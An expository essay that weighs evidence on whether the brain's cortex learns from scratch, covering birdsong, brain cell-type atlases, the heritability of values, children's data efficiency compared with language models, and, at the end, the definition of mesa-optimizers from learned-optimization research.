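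Studying a child who had lost these areas in both hemispheres would be a much better test. If language then developed normally somewhere else, such as the visual cortex, it would be hard to argue that language needs inborn knowledge in any particular place. The visual cortex of blind people does respond to grammar, but this is weaker evidence because those people still have their ordinary language areas.

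### What would refute it

Most of these findings concern layout, and Byrnes's hypothesis allows any amount of innate layout. To refute it, researchers would have to show that the cortex, striatum or cerebellum was producing a useful behaviour that the animal had not learned. An animal that can walk soon after birth, such as a lamb, would be a good subject. Experimenters can temporarily switch off a patch of cortex by cooling it, as they have done in cats. If a newborn lamb avoided a drop or followed its mother, and stopped doing so only when they cooled a particular area, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

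They would also have to rule out learning before birth, and Byrnes allows for a good deal of that. An animal in the womb can receive sounds, sensations from its own body and retinal waves. Blocking all such activity would probably kill a mammal. The zebrafish raised under anaesthetic survived and could follow a moving scene, but that ability may not depend on any region that Byrnes says must learn.

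The critic in the comments on Byrnes's essay identified a deeper problem, which is that a cortex could learn from scratch in Byrnes's sense and still contain knowledge at birth that came from natural selection. Suppose the learning rule's first step were to set every connection to its adult value. The cortex would technically have started from random connections and learned, but the genome would have supplied everything it knew. Nobody thinks the brain works this way, but practice on retinal waves is a mild version of it, because genes determine much of the pattern that the cortex learns from.

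The hypothesis is easier to test, and more interesting, if it excludes such cases and is limited to the claim that the detailed content of the cortex comes from an animal's own experience. The findings from the deprived monkeys and the children learning to read support this claim for categories in the visual cortex. The evidence is weakest for simple features such as edges. For language, nobody has yet determined whether the brain has an inborn system or two regions that are well placed to learn it.

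## How can genes direct learning without containing what is learned?

If the cortex learns most of its detailed content from experience, something else must explain why each species reliably learns what it needs. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and children learn to talk, although their brains have much the same parts and may follow similar learning rules. On the middle view, natural selection also specified what the learner finds rewarding, what it notices and when it learns. Birdsong shows how much such instructions can guide learning without an inherited copy of the skill.

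### How a songbird learns

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes how songbirds learn to sing. A young bird listens to an older one and memorises its song. It then practises thousands of times, and each time its brain compares the sound it made with the memorised song. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, signal whether a note came closer to the target or further from it. The bird gradually settles on the movements that bring it closer. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without altering it.

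The bird learns the song from a tutor, but its genes have to supply an interest in the right kind of tutor, a way to store what it hears, a circuit that compares its own singing with that memory, an urge to practise, and a switch that stops the learning during courtship. These instructions would not need to be longer if the local song were twice as complicated. Byrnes's imaginary bird inherited a standard for a good song, but a real songbird acquires much of its standard by listening and then uses it to train its singing.

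Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, describe similar sequences in other birds. Indigo buntings memorise the constellations while still in the nest, long before they navigate by them. Hormones later set which way they fly by these stars, one way for the winter and the other for the summer. A duckling memorises what its parent looks like (imprinting), and this memory then guides it in learning other skills, such as foraging. Selection fixed when these birds form the memory and how they use it, but its content comes from experience.

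### A learner and a source of rewards

Byrnes applies the same idea to the whole brain in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (2026). He divides it into a learning subsystem, made up of the regions he thinks learn from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which is everything else, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He compares the steering subsystem's contents to "business logic", the part of a company's software that applies specific rules, such as which form to attach to a tax return from Texas. Typical rules in a brain would be to raise goosebumps in the cold, or to respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food more rewarding and reducing fertility.

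The steering subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's deliberately simple example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Similarly, the same learning program can become good at chess or Go, depending on which game it is scored on. Marblestone points out that survival and reproduction would make poor rewards, because an animal would already be dead or have failed to mate before it could learn from them. Selection instead produced rewards for things that usually help animals survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth, play and exploration.

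A general drive to explore might not be enough for a human infant. Byrnes suggests that a learner driven only by curiosity could spend its life finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Newborns' tendency to look at faces, which probably depends on the midbrain, would direct their learning towards people.

Byrnes argues that both of his subsystems are at least half a billion years old. His division resembles the "triune brain" that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised, but he rejects its history, in which evolution added an emotional layer and then a thinking layer to a reptile's brain. Biologists have rejected that history too, because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers.

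He also points out that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs. This is only weak evidence that flexible behaviour needs a large learner, because among mammals the late-forming regions take up a larger share of any bigger brain, whatever their function.

### Many training signals

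Marblestone and his colleagues reached a similar view before Byrnes did, starting from machine learning. They proposed that the brain learns by adjusting its synapses to reduce cost functions, which are measures of error. They also proposed that these functions differ between brain areas and change with age, and that the learning takes place within specialised structures, such as those for short-term memory. They argued that a genome may need much less information to specify a cost function than to specify the solution to a problem.

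One of their examples starts from the fact that objects rarely appear or vanish. A cost function for a visual area could therefore penalise activity that changes quickly:

Cost = average of [r(t + 1) − r(t)]²

Here r(t) is a neuron's activity at time t. A neuron whose activity never changed would reduce this expression to zero, so models of this kind also require activity to vary over longer periods. A neuron can meet both requirements by responding steadily to an object as it turns, because the image changes from moment to moment but the object stays the same. The rule fits on one line and describes no particular object. It would also explain why Wood's chicks needed smooth visual input to learn to recognise objects.

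General rules like this may miss things, such as hands, that matter a great deal to an animal but make up little of what it sees. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a computer model that learned to recognise hands without anyone labelling them. It began with a simple detector for "mover events", in which one thing sets another in motion. The mover is usually a hand, so these events gave the model examples of what hands look like. Once it recognised hands, it could learn which way a face was looking by assuming that people tend to look towards hands. An infant who can follow someone's gaze can learn from whatever that person is attending to.

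The starting detector is plausible, since newly hatched chicks can tell self-moving objects from pushed ones. But the model shows only that such a sequence could work, not that infants go through it.

In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone restates the 2016 proposal in Byrnes's terms. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals, where neuroscience has most to offer. His best evidence for a variety of signals comes from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different part of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. Nobody has a comparable list for the human cortex. It is also not known how the cortex would use an error signal to correct synapses many steps from the output, although Marblestone and colleagues describe several circuits that might do it.

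### Counting types of neuron

If the steering subsystem contains many unrelated rules while the learning subsystem repeats a few circuits, the steering subsystem should have more types of cell. Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that it does. Researchers have mapped the cell types of the whole mouse brain by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells and grouping cells with similar patterns. The resulting atlases contain thousands of types. Neurons are most varied in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus have far more neurons, but different parts of each contain largely the same types.

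This was a surprise because the neuroscientist Richard Masland had estimated that the cortex alone might contain as many as 1,000 cell types. He based the estimate partly on the retina, which has dozens of types, many of which perform a specific computation.

Chen and Macosko describe the difference as two power laws:

T ∝ Nᵃ

The number of types, T, is proportional to N^*a*, where N is the number of neurons and the exponent *a* is below one in the learning subsystem and above one in the steering subsystem. For example, a tenfold increase in neurons would bring 1.6 times as many types with an exponent of 0.2, and 16 times as many with an exponent of 1.2.

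They explain the low exponent by comparing the cortex to an artificial network, which engineers can often improve by adding more units of the same kind. Extra units give an animal more capacity to store what it learns, but they do little to improve a reflex, and each new reflex needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for instance, requires a brainstem circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in order and coordinates them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. On this account, selection could double the size of the cortex in the human line with few new instructions, which is consistent with the discovery of human-specific genes that make existing cells divide more.

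The mouse atlases compare regions within one species, so they can't establish that the number of cell types stayed nearly constant as the cortex grew during evolution. That would take similar counts from many species. Human data show part of the same pattern. Kimberly Siletti, Sten Linnarsson and colleagues (2023) analysed more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 sites in three human brains, and also found great variety among neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain.

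The variety of cell types is a less certain measure of inherited design. The count depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. Siletti and colleagues reported 461 clusters, which they split into 3,313 smaller ones. The clusters also largely matched the part of the embryo the cells came from, so some of the variety in the brainstem may reflect how it develops rather than how many separate jobs it does.

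A count of cell types also leaves out most of the wiring. Gradients of molecules can produce an orderly map, like the one in the superior colliculus, among cells of a single type. The cortex could inherit a good deal of structure in the same way, or through the starting strengths of its connections, without extra cell types. So the atlases fit Byrnes's division of the brain but don't show that the cortex starts without knowledge. They also aren't fully independent support for that division, because Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes in the acknowledgements to *Cellular Scaling Laws* for inspiring the two-subsystem concept and helping with the writing.

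Experiments that activate particular cells are more direct evidence for inborn drives. Chen and Macosko cite rodent studies where stimulating specific groups of cells in the steering subsystem produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. People with electrodes in the midbrain or hypothalamus have reported despair and shame. These results show that stimulating deep brain regions can produce complex feelings, but not how an adult's learned thoughts come to activate the same regions.

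### Concepts without a fixed address

A reward for sweetness is fairly easy to build, because the signal starts at the tongue and development can connect it to the brainstem the same way in everyone. The pointing problem is that a learned concept is much harder to connect. If selection favoured a fear of death, an inherited wiring rule would have to link the neurons that represent death to the circuits for fear. But children acquire the concept years after birth, and different neurons will represent it in different people, so no rule could specify in advance which ones to connect.

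In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner imagines engineers who want an AI system to value trees. The trained system will probably have a concept of a tree somewhere in its network, but before training nobody can write a program that will find it. Turner argues that the genome likewise can't specify in advance where to find a person's thoughts about their family, cheating on a partner or a rival's higher status. He concludes that genes supply relatively simple machinery, such as learning rules, a rough architecture, and rewards triggered by signals from fixed places like the retina.

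The pointing problem would also explain why mammals process vision twice, in the visual cortex and in the superior colliculus. Byrnes thinks this duplication is necessary, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden considers it clumsy design. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, development can't connect its detector for an approaching hawk to the circuit for running away, because nobody could predict which neurons will become that detector, or whether any will. The colliculus forms its detector in a predictable place, so natural selection could wire it to an escape response.

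Turner considers the objection that concepts might also form in predictable places in the brain. He replies that people blind from birth still care about other people, even though their brain functions are arranged very differently. But some areas, such as the one for body parts, keep much the same role in blind people, which weakens his reply.

A better reply is that these locations are only approximate. Byrnes, commenting on *The heritability of human values*, accepts that the concept of death might be in the same part of the temporal lobe in most people, perhaps even to the millimetre. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and a rule connecting all of them to fear would make people afraid of many other things too.

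### Ways around the problem

An inherited circuit doesn't have to locate a concept if learning can form the connection. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, mostly in and around the striatum. Each receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one that produces goosebumps or starts an escape. A standard learning rule shows how this could work:

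p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Change in wᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of cortical neuron i, wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the predictor, p is the prediction, s is the steering signal that follows, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose a barking dog repeatedly frightens a child. Neurons that represent dogs are active just before the fear signal, so their connections to the predictor strengthen, and eventually the thought of a dog is enough to predict fear. Genes have to specify only where s comes from, not which neurons will represent dogs.

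Marblestone illustrates the idea with laughter. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A predictor trained on such moments could later respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, including jokes. Researchers have found circuits of roughly this kind in tickled rats. Extending the explanation to human humour is speculative, and Marblestone says the details of the broader theory are far from validated.

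Thought Assessors would also need suitable training examples. The steering subsystem has to detect some real cases by itself before a predictor can learn to anticipate them. This is easy for pain but hard for death, because a person who dies can't learn from it. Byrnes doubts that people inherit a specific fear of death.

Imprinting avoids the problem by using a crude detector. An inborn circuit picks out roughly the right thing at an early age, when there is little else to confuse it with, and a more detailed learned circuit then takes over. A reader commenting on Turner's essay calls this proxy matching. The method should fail when the wrong thing is present at the critical time, as it did for the cotton mice raised by another species.

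Another commenter points out that animals regulated their bodies long before they had a large cortex. Older systems already signalled hunger, injury and arousal, so selection could use these signals to guide learning in the cortex, which could then learn from experience which objects and events change those bodily states.

Inborn attention could explain some of what people usually attribute to inborn fear. Research quoted in a discussion of Byrnes's essay *Heritability* found that infants aged six to nine months had a larger drop in heart rate when watching snakes than when watching elephants. A slower heart rate is a sign of attention rather than fear. A child who looks longer at snakes has more chances to learn to fear them, which might explain why phobias of snakes are more common than phobias of electrical sockets.

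Turner's argument therefore rules out much less than his title suggests. It is a good argument against inherited connections from a learned concept to an emotion, but it doesn't show a limit on how specific a value can become when inborn signals, attention and a predictable environment shape learning.

### If values are learned, why are they heritable?

Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope built on the argument in "shard theory", which holds that people learn their values from crude inborn rewards. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this comes close to a blank slate. Twin and adoption studies find that moral, religious and political values are all partly heritable. Heritability also tends to rise from childhood to adulthood, whereas Miller would expect it to fall if genes set up only a few rewards and upbringing shaped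 everything else.

Miller also rejected the pointing problem itself. He argued that a genome doesn't have to find a finished trait to influence it, because genetic variants build slightly different bodies and selection keeps the ones that work, and that if the problem were real, selection could not have produced a spine or a heart either. But a spine doesn't have to connect to anything the animal learns later. Pope replied that the pointing problem limits which mechanisms could shape values, much as chemistry limits how a cell can work, and that he had never expected values to be free of genetic influence. He guessed roughly that genes explain about half of the variation in values.

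The twin studies can't settle the matter, because a learned trait can be heritable too. For example, *The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter* reports that Miller himself, with colleagues, found that identical twins are more alike in how they use mobile phones than non-identical twins are. Selection can't have produced genes for using phones. Genes presumably affect broader traits, such as sociability, which then affect how much people call and text. Divorce, another example in *Heritability*, is heritable for similar reasons.

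Byrnes goes further and argues that learning from inborn rewards should make values heritable. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he suggests that people inherit slightly different reward functions and, over the years, settle into ways of thinking and living that suit their own. Parents have little power to override this. They may praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, while a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might be rewarded for them 3,000 times a day. The numbers are only illustrative, but inborn rewards are better timed and more precise than praise.

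The same account explains why heritability rises with age. Children live where their parents choose and hear mostly what their parents say. Adults try different jobs, friends and ideas, so they are more likely to find ones that appeal to them. Byrnes imagines a woman who is disposed to like authoritarian politics but first hears an argument for it when she leaves home.

Miller's claim that evolved values may be numerous and specific is better supported. He cites Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued from the late 1980s that a genome can leave out any information that every child is sure to encounter, such as how falling objects behave. Selection can then produce a reliable, specialised ability that still develops through experience, and calling it "learned" may discourage people from asking what it is for. Byrnes agrees that the inborn rewards are not crude. He guesses that describing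 them would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. Three thousand lines of 40 characters would take up 120 kilobytes, about 0.15 percent of the functional human genome.

However, nobody has written those lines, and Byrnes says he doesn't yet know what kind of reward function would make defiant thoughts pleasant or authoritarian arguments attractive. Until someone can specify one and find the circuit that computes it, the heritability of political values is compatible with his account but is not evidence for it.

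## Do children learn from little data because evolution supplied a head start?

A child's inborn rewards and learning rules have very little experience to work with by the standards of machine learning. A four-year-old can hold a conversation after hearing perhaps 20 million words, while a language model needs far more text to become fluent. Natural selection may explain the difference, but a comparison between children and machines can show this only if it counts the same things for both.

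### Counting words and hours

Children hear about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in their first four years, according to an estimate in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). The number varies a lot between children. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year, and *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites estimates from 6 to 60 million by age five.

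Developers of the leading language models rarely publish how much text they use, but Alibaba reported training its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is very roughly 27 trillion words, or 900,000 times the 30 million that a typical five-year-old might have heard.

The gap is much smaller for vision. A child who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 18,000 hours of visual experience by age five. Meta trained its video model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours, about 55 times as much.

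A word count also leaves out most of what a child takes in. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated how much data reaches a four-year-old's brain through the two optic nerves, which have about two million fibres between them:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

By his estimate, that was about 50 times the text used to train a large language model in 2024. But one moment looks much like the next, so most of those bytes add nothing new. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language too, so sight can't be essential for learning to talk.

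Children also get answers when they speak, and they can choose what to look at, pick up or ask about. This kind of contact can affect what they learn. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, American nine-month-olds who played with a Mandarin speaker over 12 sessions learned to tell apart two Mandarin sounds, but infants who got the same material from a recording did not.

The comparison is also unfair to large language models because they learn dozens of languages, several programming languages and much of an encyclopaedia, which a five-year-old is not expected to do. A fair comparison would train a model on a child's data and test it only for a child's abilities.

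A child might manage with so little data because selection supplied knowledge of language itself. Selection might instead have supplied a weaker inductive bias, such as a tendency to look for phrases inside phrases, or a general learning algorithm that gets more out of any data. Or the data may be richer than the word count suggests. Only this last explanation seems to leave evolution out, and even then inborn interests would determine much of what a child looks at and listens to.

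### Rules that children rarely hear

Chomsky's argument for inborn grammar, known as the poverty of the stimulus, is clearest with questions. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child could infer from this that the first "is" always moves. But in "The man who is tall is happy", the second "is" moves because it belongs to the main clause, which gives "Is the man who is tall happy?"

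The argument has four steps:

1. The sentences a child hears are compatible with several rules.
2. They contain too little evidence to rule out the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
4. Children must therefore have an inborn bias towards it, and the bias must be specific to language.

The third step is fairly secure. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children aged three to five ask questions of this kind. The children made many mistakes, but they hardly ever moved the first verb.

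The second step is weaker. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 1,000 sentences addressed to children would settle the matter. But sentences addressed to children average four or five words, so a child who hears ten million words could still hear up to about 2,000 useful examples. Other kinds of sentence might also provide indirect evidence.

The fourth step claims both that children need a bias to learn language and that this bias is specific to language. Any learner that generalises needs some bias, but it may not have to be specific to language. A general preference for hierarchical patterns might be enough, and it would also help with planning a meal or understanding a family tree.

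The deaf children who created Nicaragua's new sign language had no complete language to copy. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived apart from one another and used improvised gestures with their families. When new schools in Managua brought deaf children together, they began to develop a shared sign language, and younger children who joined later made it more systematic.

Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) asked Nicaraguan signers of different ages to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans gestured the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as the oldest signers usually did. Signers who had entered the schools in later years more often made one sign for rolling and another for descending. Splitting an event into parts and combining signs for them is a basic property of language, and these children used it far more than the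 people they had learned from.

Richer data can't easily explain this, so the children must have brought some bias of their own. The bias could be a weak general preference rather than one about grammar, because weak preferences can build up over several generations of learners. In laboratory experiments by Simon Kirby and colleagues, adults learned an invented language from the previous participant's attempts, and the language became more regular as it passed from person to person. In Nicaragua, though, children who arrived young changed the language most, which suggests that the bias is stronger in childhood.

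### Models on a child's word budget

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a single error, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent.

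*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared models from several years of this research. The best, a 2024 design called GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. The 2026 entries had not beaten it by May, when the best English score on the leaderboard was 80.75 percent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

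Those scores are close to what models achieve with far more data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama trained on trillions of tokens. The small models do much worse on tests of knowledge about the world. On a test of everyday knowledge where guessing scores 50 percent, the best result in the 100-million-word category was 59.54 percent (*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). *Baby Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on transcripts from individual children's homes. Much of the extra data in the 900,000-fold gap therefore seems to add knowledge rather than common grammar.

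BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, however, while the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare ones. Yang and colleagues built a test for four of these. They trained models on text that was about three-quarters transcribed speech, after removing every sentence they counted as direct evidence for the rules. The rules were:

- **Questions:** the rule about which verb moves.
- **Islands:** "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
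- **Binding:** in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word can't be "himself".
- **Wanna:** "Who do you want to laugh?" can't become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right. The five-word model only tracks which words tend to follow one another in runs of up to five, so it can't represent the structure of a sentence.

| Rule | Five-word model, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million (direct evidence included) |
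|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 61 | 56 | 54 | 52 |
| Islands | 58 | 68 | 72 | 82 |
| Binding | 45 | 53 | 65 | 73 |
| Wanna | 77 | 78 | 85 | 92 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that inborn syntax is not the only possible route to these rules. The results for islands and binding support this conclusion, since the transformer improved with more data and beat the five-word model. The "wanna" result is less impressive, because at 10 million words a model that doesn't represent structure did equally well. The transformer was barely above chance on questions, the classic case, and got no better with more data. An earlier experiment, *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), trained networks on 8.5 million words of speech from children's homes. These networks also favoured questions based on word order, an error that children very rarely make.

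GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on every part of the test, so a network without built-in grammar can learn these four rules from enough text. Children learn them from much less. To see what might help, Yang and colleagues gave small models three head starts. They trained one model on nested brackets before English, guided another's attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence, and gave a third a short memory that lengthened during training. These changes improved grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four rules. If an evolved bias explains children's success, it is probably not one of these three.

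If a general learner succeeded on realistic data, that would show that children could do without inborn grammar, though not that they do. If it failed, that would show only that this particular learner wasn't good enough. Bazin and colleagues therefore argue that the BabyLM results neither refute nor prove the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

They also doubt that the training is realistic. Most models go through their data 3 to 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once, though the child may replay memories. Only about 10 percent of one winning model's data was speech addressed to children. Replacing such speech with Wikipedia made no consistent difference to the scores, which suggests that models and children use their data differently.

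*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children learn more from each additional word of input as they grow, while language models do not, even when they train on speech addressed to children. This could mean that children have a better learning algorithm, that their brains are maturing, or that they have learned useful strategies, such as following a speaker's gaze.

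Adding feedback or pictures to training has so far helped language models surprisingly little. The 2025 challenge let a larger model give feedback to a smaller one, but the best result was still below that of ordinary training on text. Only one team entered the category for text with pictures, and it did not beat the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence about children, because captions and scores from another model are poor substitutes for what a parent provides.

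### Through a child's camera

Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2024) used data closer to a child's own. A boy in Australia had worn a head-mounted camera for about an hour twice a week from the age of six months. The researchers trained a network on 61 hours of these recordings to match video frames with the words spoken at the time. When tested on which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball", the network was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to three children, with seven times as much transcribed speech, and found that networks could learn words from each child's recordings.

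So a small part of one child's experience contains enough information to link some common nouns to objects. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) cautions that tests of such models tend to be small and cover few words. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) notes that the earlier networks trained repeatedly on shuffled recordings, while a child experiences events once and in order. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that such differences undermine any conclusion about children.

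Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) partly answered this objection in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. The network received one full video frame and a tenth of another frame from less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest. To do this well, it had to work out from a few patches how everything in the scene had moved.

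The researchers then used the trained network to find objects by shifting one small patch of a picture and having the network predict what else would move. They counted everything predicted to move with the patch as part of the same object. This method rivalled systems trained on human labels on a test of picking out objects. The network also identified which of two points was further away with over 90 percent accuracy, and correctly predicted almost all of a set of simple physical events, such as what happens to an object when a hand removes its support.

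A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well. So did versions that went through that video only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled within periods of up to a day. The learning method mattered a great deal. V-JEPA 2's training method did worse on the same children's videos, and the new network did much worse when the researchers hid equal parts of both frames.

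Aw and colleagues think their results challenge theories in which infants inherit extensive knowledge of objects. They suggest that evolution supplied the learning method and the procedures for using what the network learned, such as shifting a patch to find an object. These procedures are short enough to fit in a genome, but the researchers wrote them by hand, and nobody has found them in a brain.

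The experiment also can't rule out core knowledge in young infants. The videos started when the children were about five months old, and infants that age already pass some of Spelke's tests. The children also aimed the cameras themselves, so any inborn tendency to look at hands, faces or moving things shaped the data.

### Chicks and networks in the same room

Machines usually need thousands to millions of labelled images to learn what Wood's chicks learned from a single object (*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). Researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving a network almost the same visual experience as the chicks had.

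*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video game engine and trained convolutional networks on images of what a simulated animal would have seen as it moved around inside. The networks then recognised the object from new angles, as the chicks did.

The built-in layout of convolutional networks could have given them an advantage. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) repeated the comparison with transformers, which have much less built-in structure. The transformers also learned to recognise the object, though the convolutional networks did about 7 percentage points better. Both kinds of network learned by treating images close together in time as views of the same thing, much like the cost function that penalises rapid change. A short learning rule can therefore replace much inherited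 knowledge about shape. But researchers still had to train a small classifier to read out each network's answer, whereas a chick simply walks towards the object it knows.

### Evolving a faster learner

None of these networks had evolved. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated how selection might prepare a network to learn. They trained each network in a generation briefly on a task, then produced the next generation from those that did best afterwards. The offspring inherited their parents' connection strengths from before training, with small random changes, so unlike the networks in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, they could not inherit what their parents had learned.

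In one task, a network had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. A network with random starting connections needed 1,597 passes through the data on average. After 4,000 generations of selection, a network needed only 148. The networks with random starting connections learned to separate plants from animals first and then birds from fish, while the evolved networks learned to separate all the categories at once.

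Before training, the evolved networks showed no sign of this advantage. Their errors on the task had stayed the same or increased over the generations. If brains can evolve in this way, a newborn's failure on a test doesn't show that selection left it unprepared for that skill.

The journal eLife called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that the networks inherited every connection strength, which is more information than a genome can hold, and asked for a comparison without selection to show how much selection contributed. Another pointed out that the method closely resembles earlier ones, and that Hinton and Nowlan had already simulated inherited starting points for learning.

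Another problem is that the networks evolved and trained on the same facts. Selection may have stored something about those facts, or it may have made the network's internal patterns for different items easier to tell apart, as one reviewer suspected. Children, however, have to learn words that did not exist when their ancestors were evolving. Barabási and colleagues' experiment with alphabets is closer to that situation because the test characters were new.

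### Skills too new for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an evolutionary head start can't fully explain why people learn from so little data. He thinks evolution may well have given people a large head start in vision, hearing and movement. For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because human vision is already good. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, even though their ancestors did neither. He concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

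Sutskever is right that selection can't have prepared people specifically for written mathematics or programming. Written mathematics is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations, and for most of that time few people practised it. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only 200 bits to the whole genome. Programming has existed for about three generations. His claim is less convincing for language, because people have probably been talking for at least 100,000 years.

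His conclusion still leaves evolution in the explanation, since selection would have produced the better learning algorithm. The head start would then be general instead of specific to a subject.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains recent skills differently, through what he calls neuronal recycling. In his account, learning to read adapts a part of the visual cortex that evolved to recognise objects. Letter shapes suit this region because people chose them to be easy to see. In 2010 he and his colleagues scanned literate and illiterate adults and found that as this region's response to words increased with literacy, its response to faces decreased slightly.

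Something similar may be true of mathematics. Marie Amalric and Dehaene (2016) had 15 professional mathematicians judge advanced mathematical statements. The task activated regions that also respond to simple numbers, with little activity in the language areas. Even newborns seem to have a rough sense of quantity, so an evolutionarily old system could have given mathematics a starting point.

This reply weakens Sutskever's argument, because a new skill can benefit from an old bias. But a system that can barely tell 4 from 8 does far less than algebra requires. Recycling may explain where in the brain people learn mathematics, but not how they learn to prove a theorem. A circuit that evolved for one purpose also has to be quite flexible for learning to adapt it to another.

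People may also learn these skills from more data than it seems. A teenager's ten hours of driving practice follow nearly 60,000 waking hours of looking and moving. A pupil who has an hour of mathematics every school day for 12 years gets more than 2,000 hours of instruction, and the teachers and textbooks present in order what took mathematicians centuries to work out. To show that the human learning algorithm is better, researchers would have to compare people and machines on a task unlike anything either has met before, and give both the same number of examples.

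## Which part of machine learning corresponds to evolution?

A language model may train on 900,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. If training corresponds to childhood, the model learns much more slowly than a child. The difference is weaker evidence of slow learning if training also has to do what natural selection did before the child was born. Researchers disagree about which interpretation is right, and this affects how they expect people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how much computing they think it will take.

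### Four ways to line them up

One common answer compares evolution to training and the brain to the trained model. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard terms for this comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or designs for ones that score highly on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, although a person optimized its shape to hold water in. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for a network. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, if it works by searching through plans. The paper calls the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

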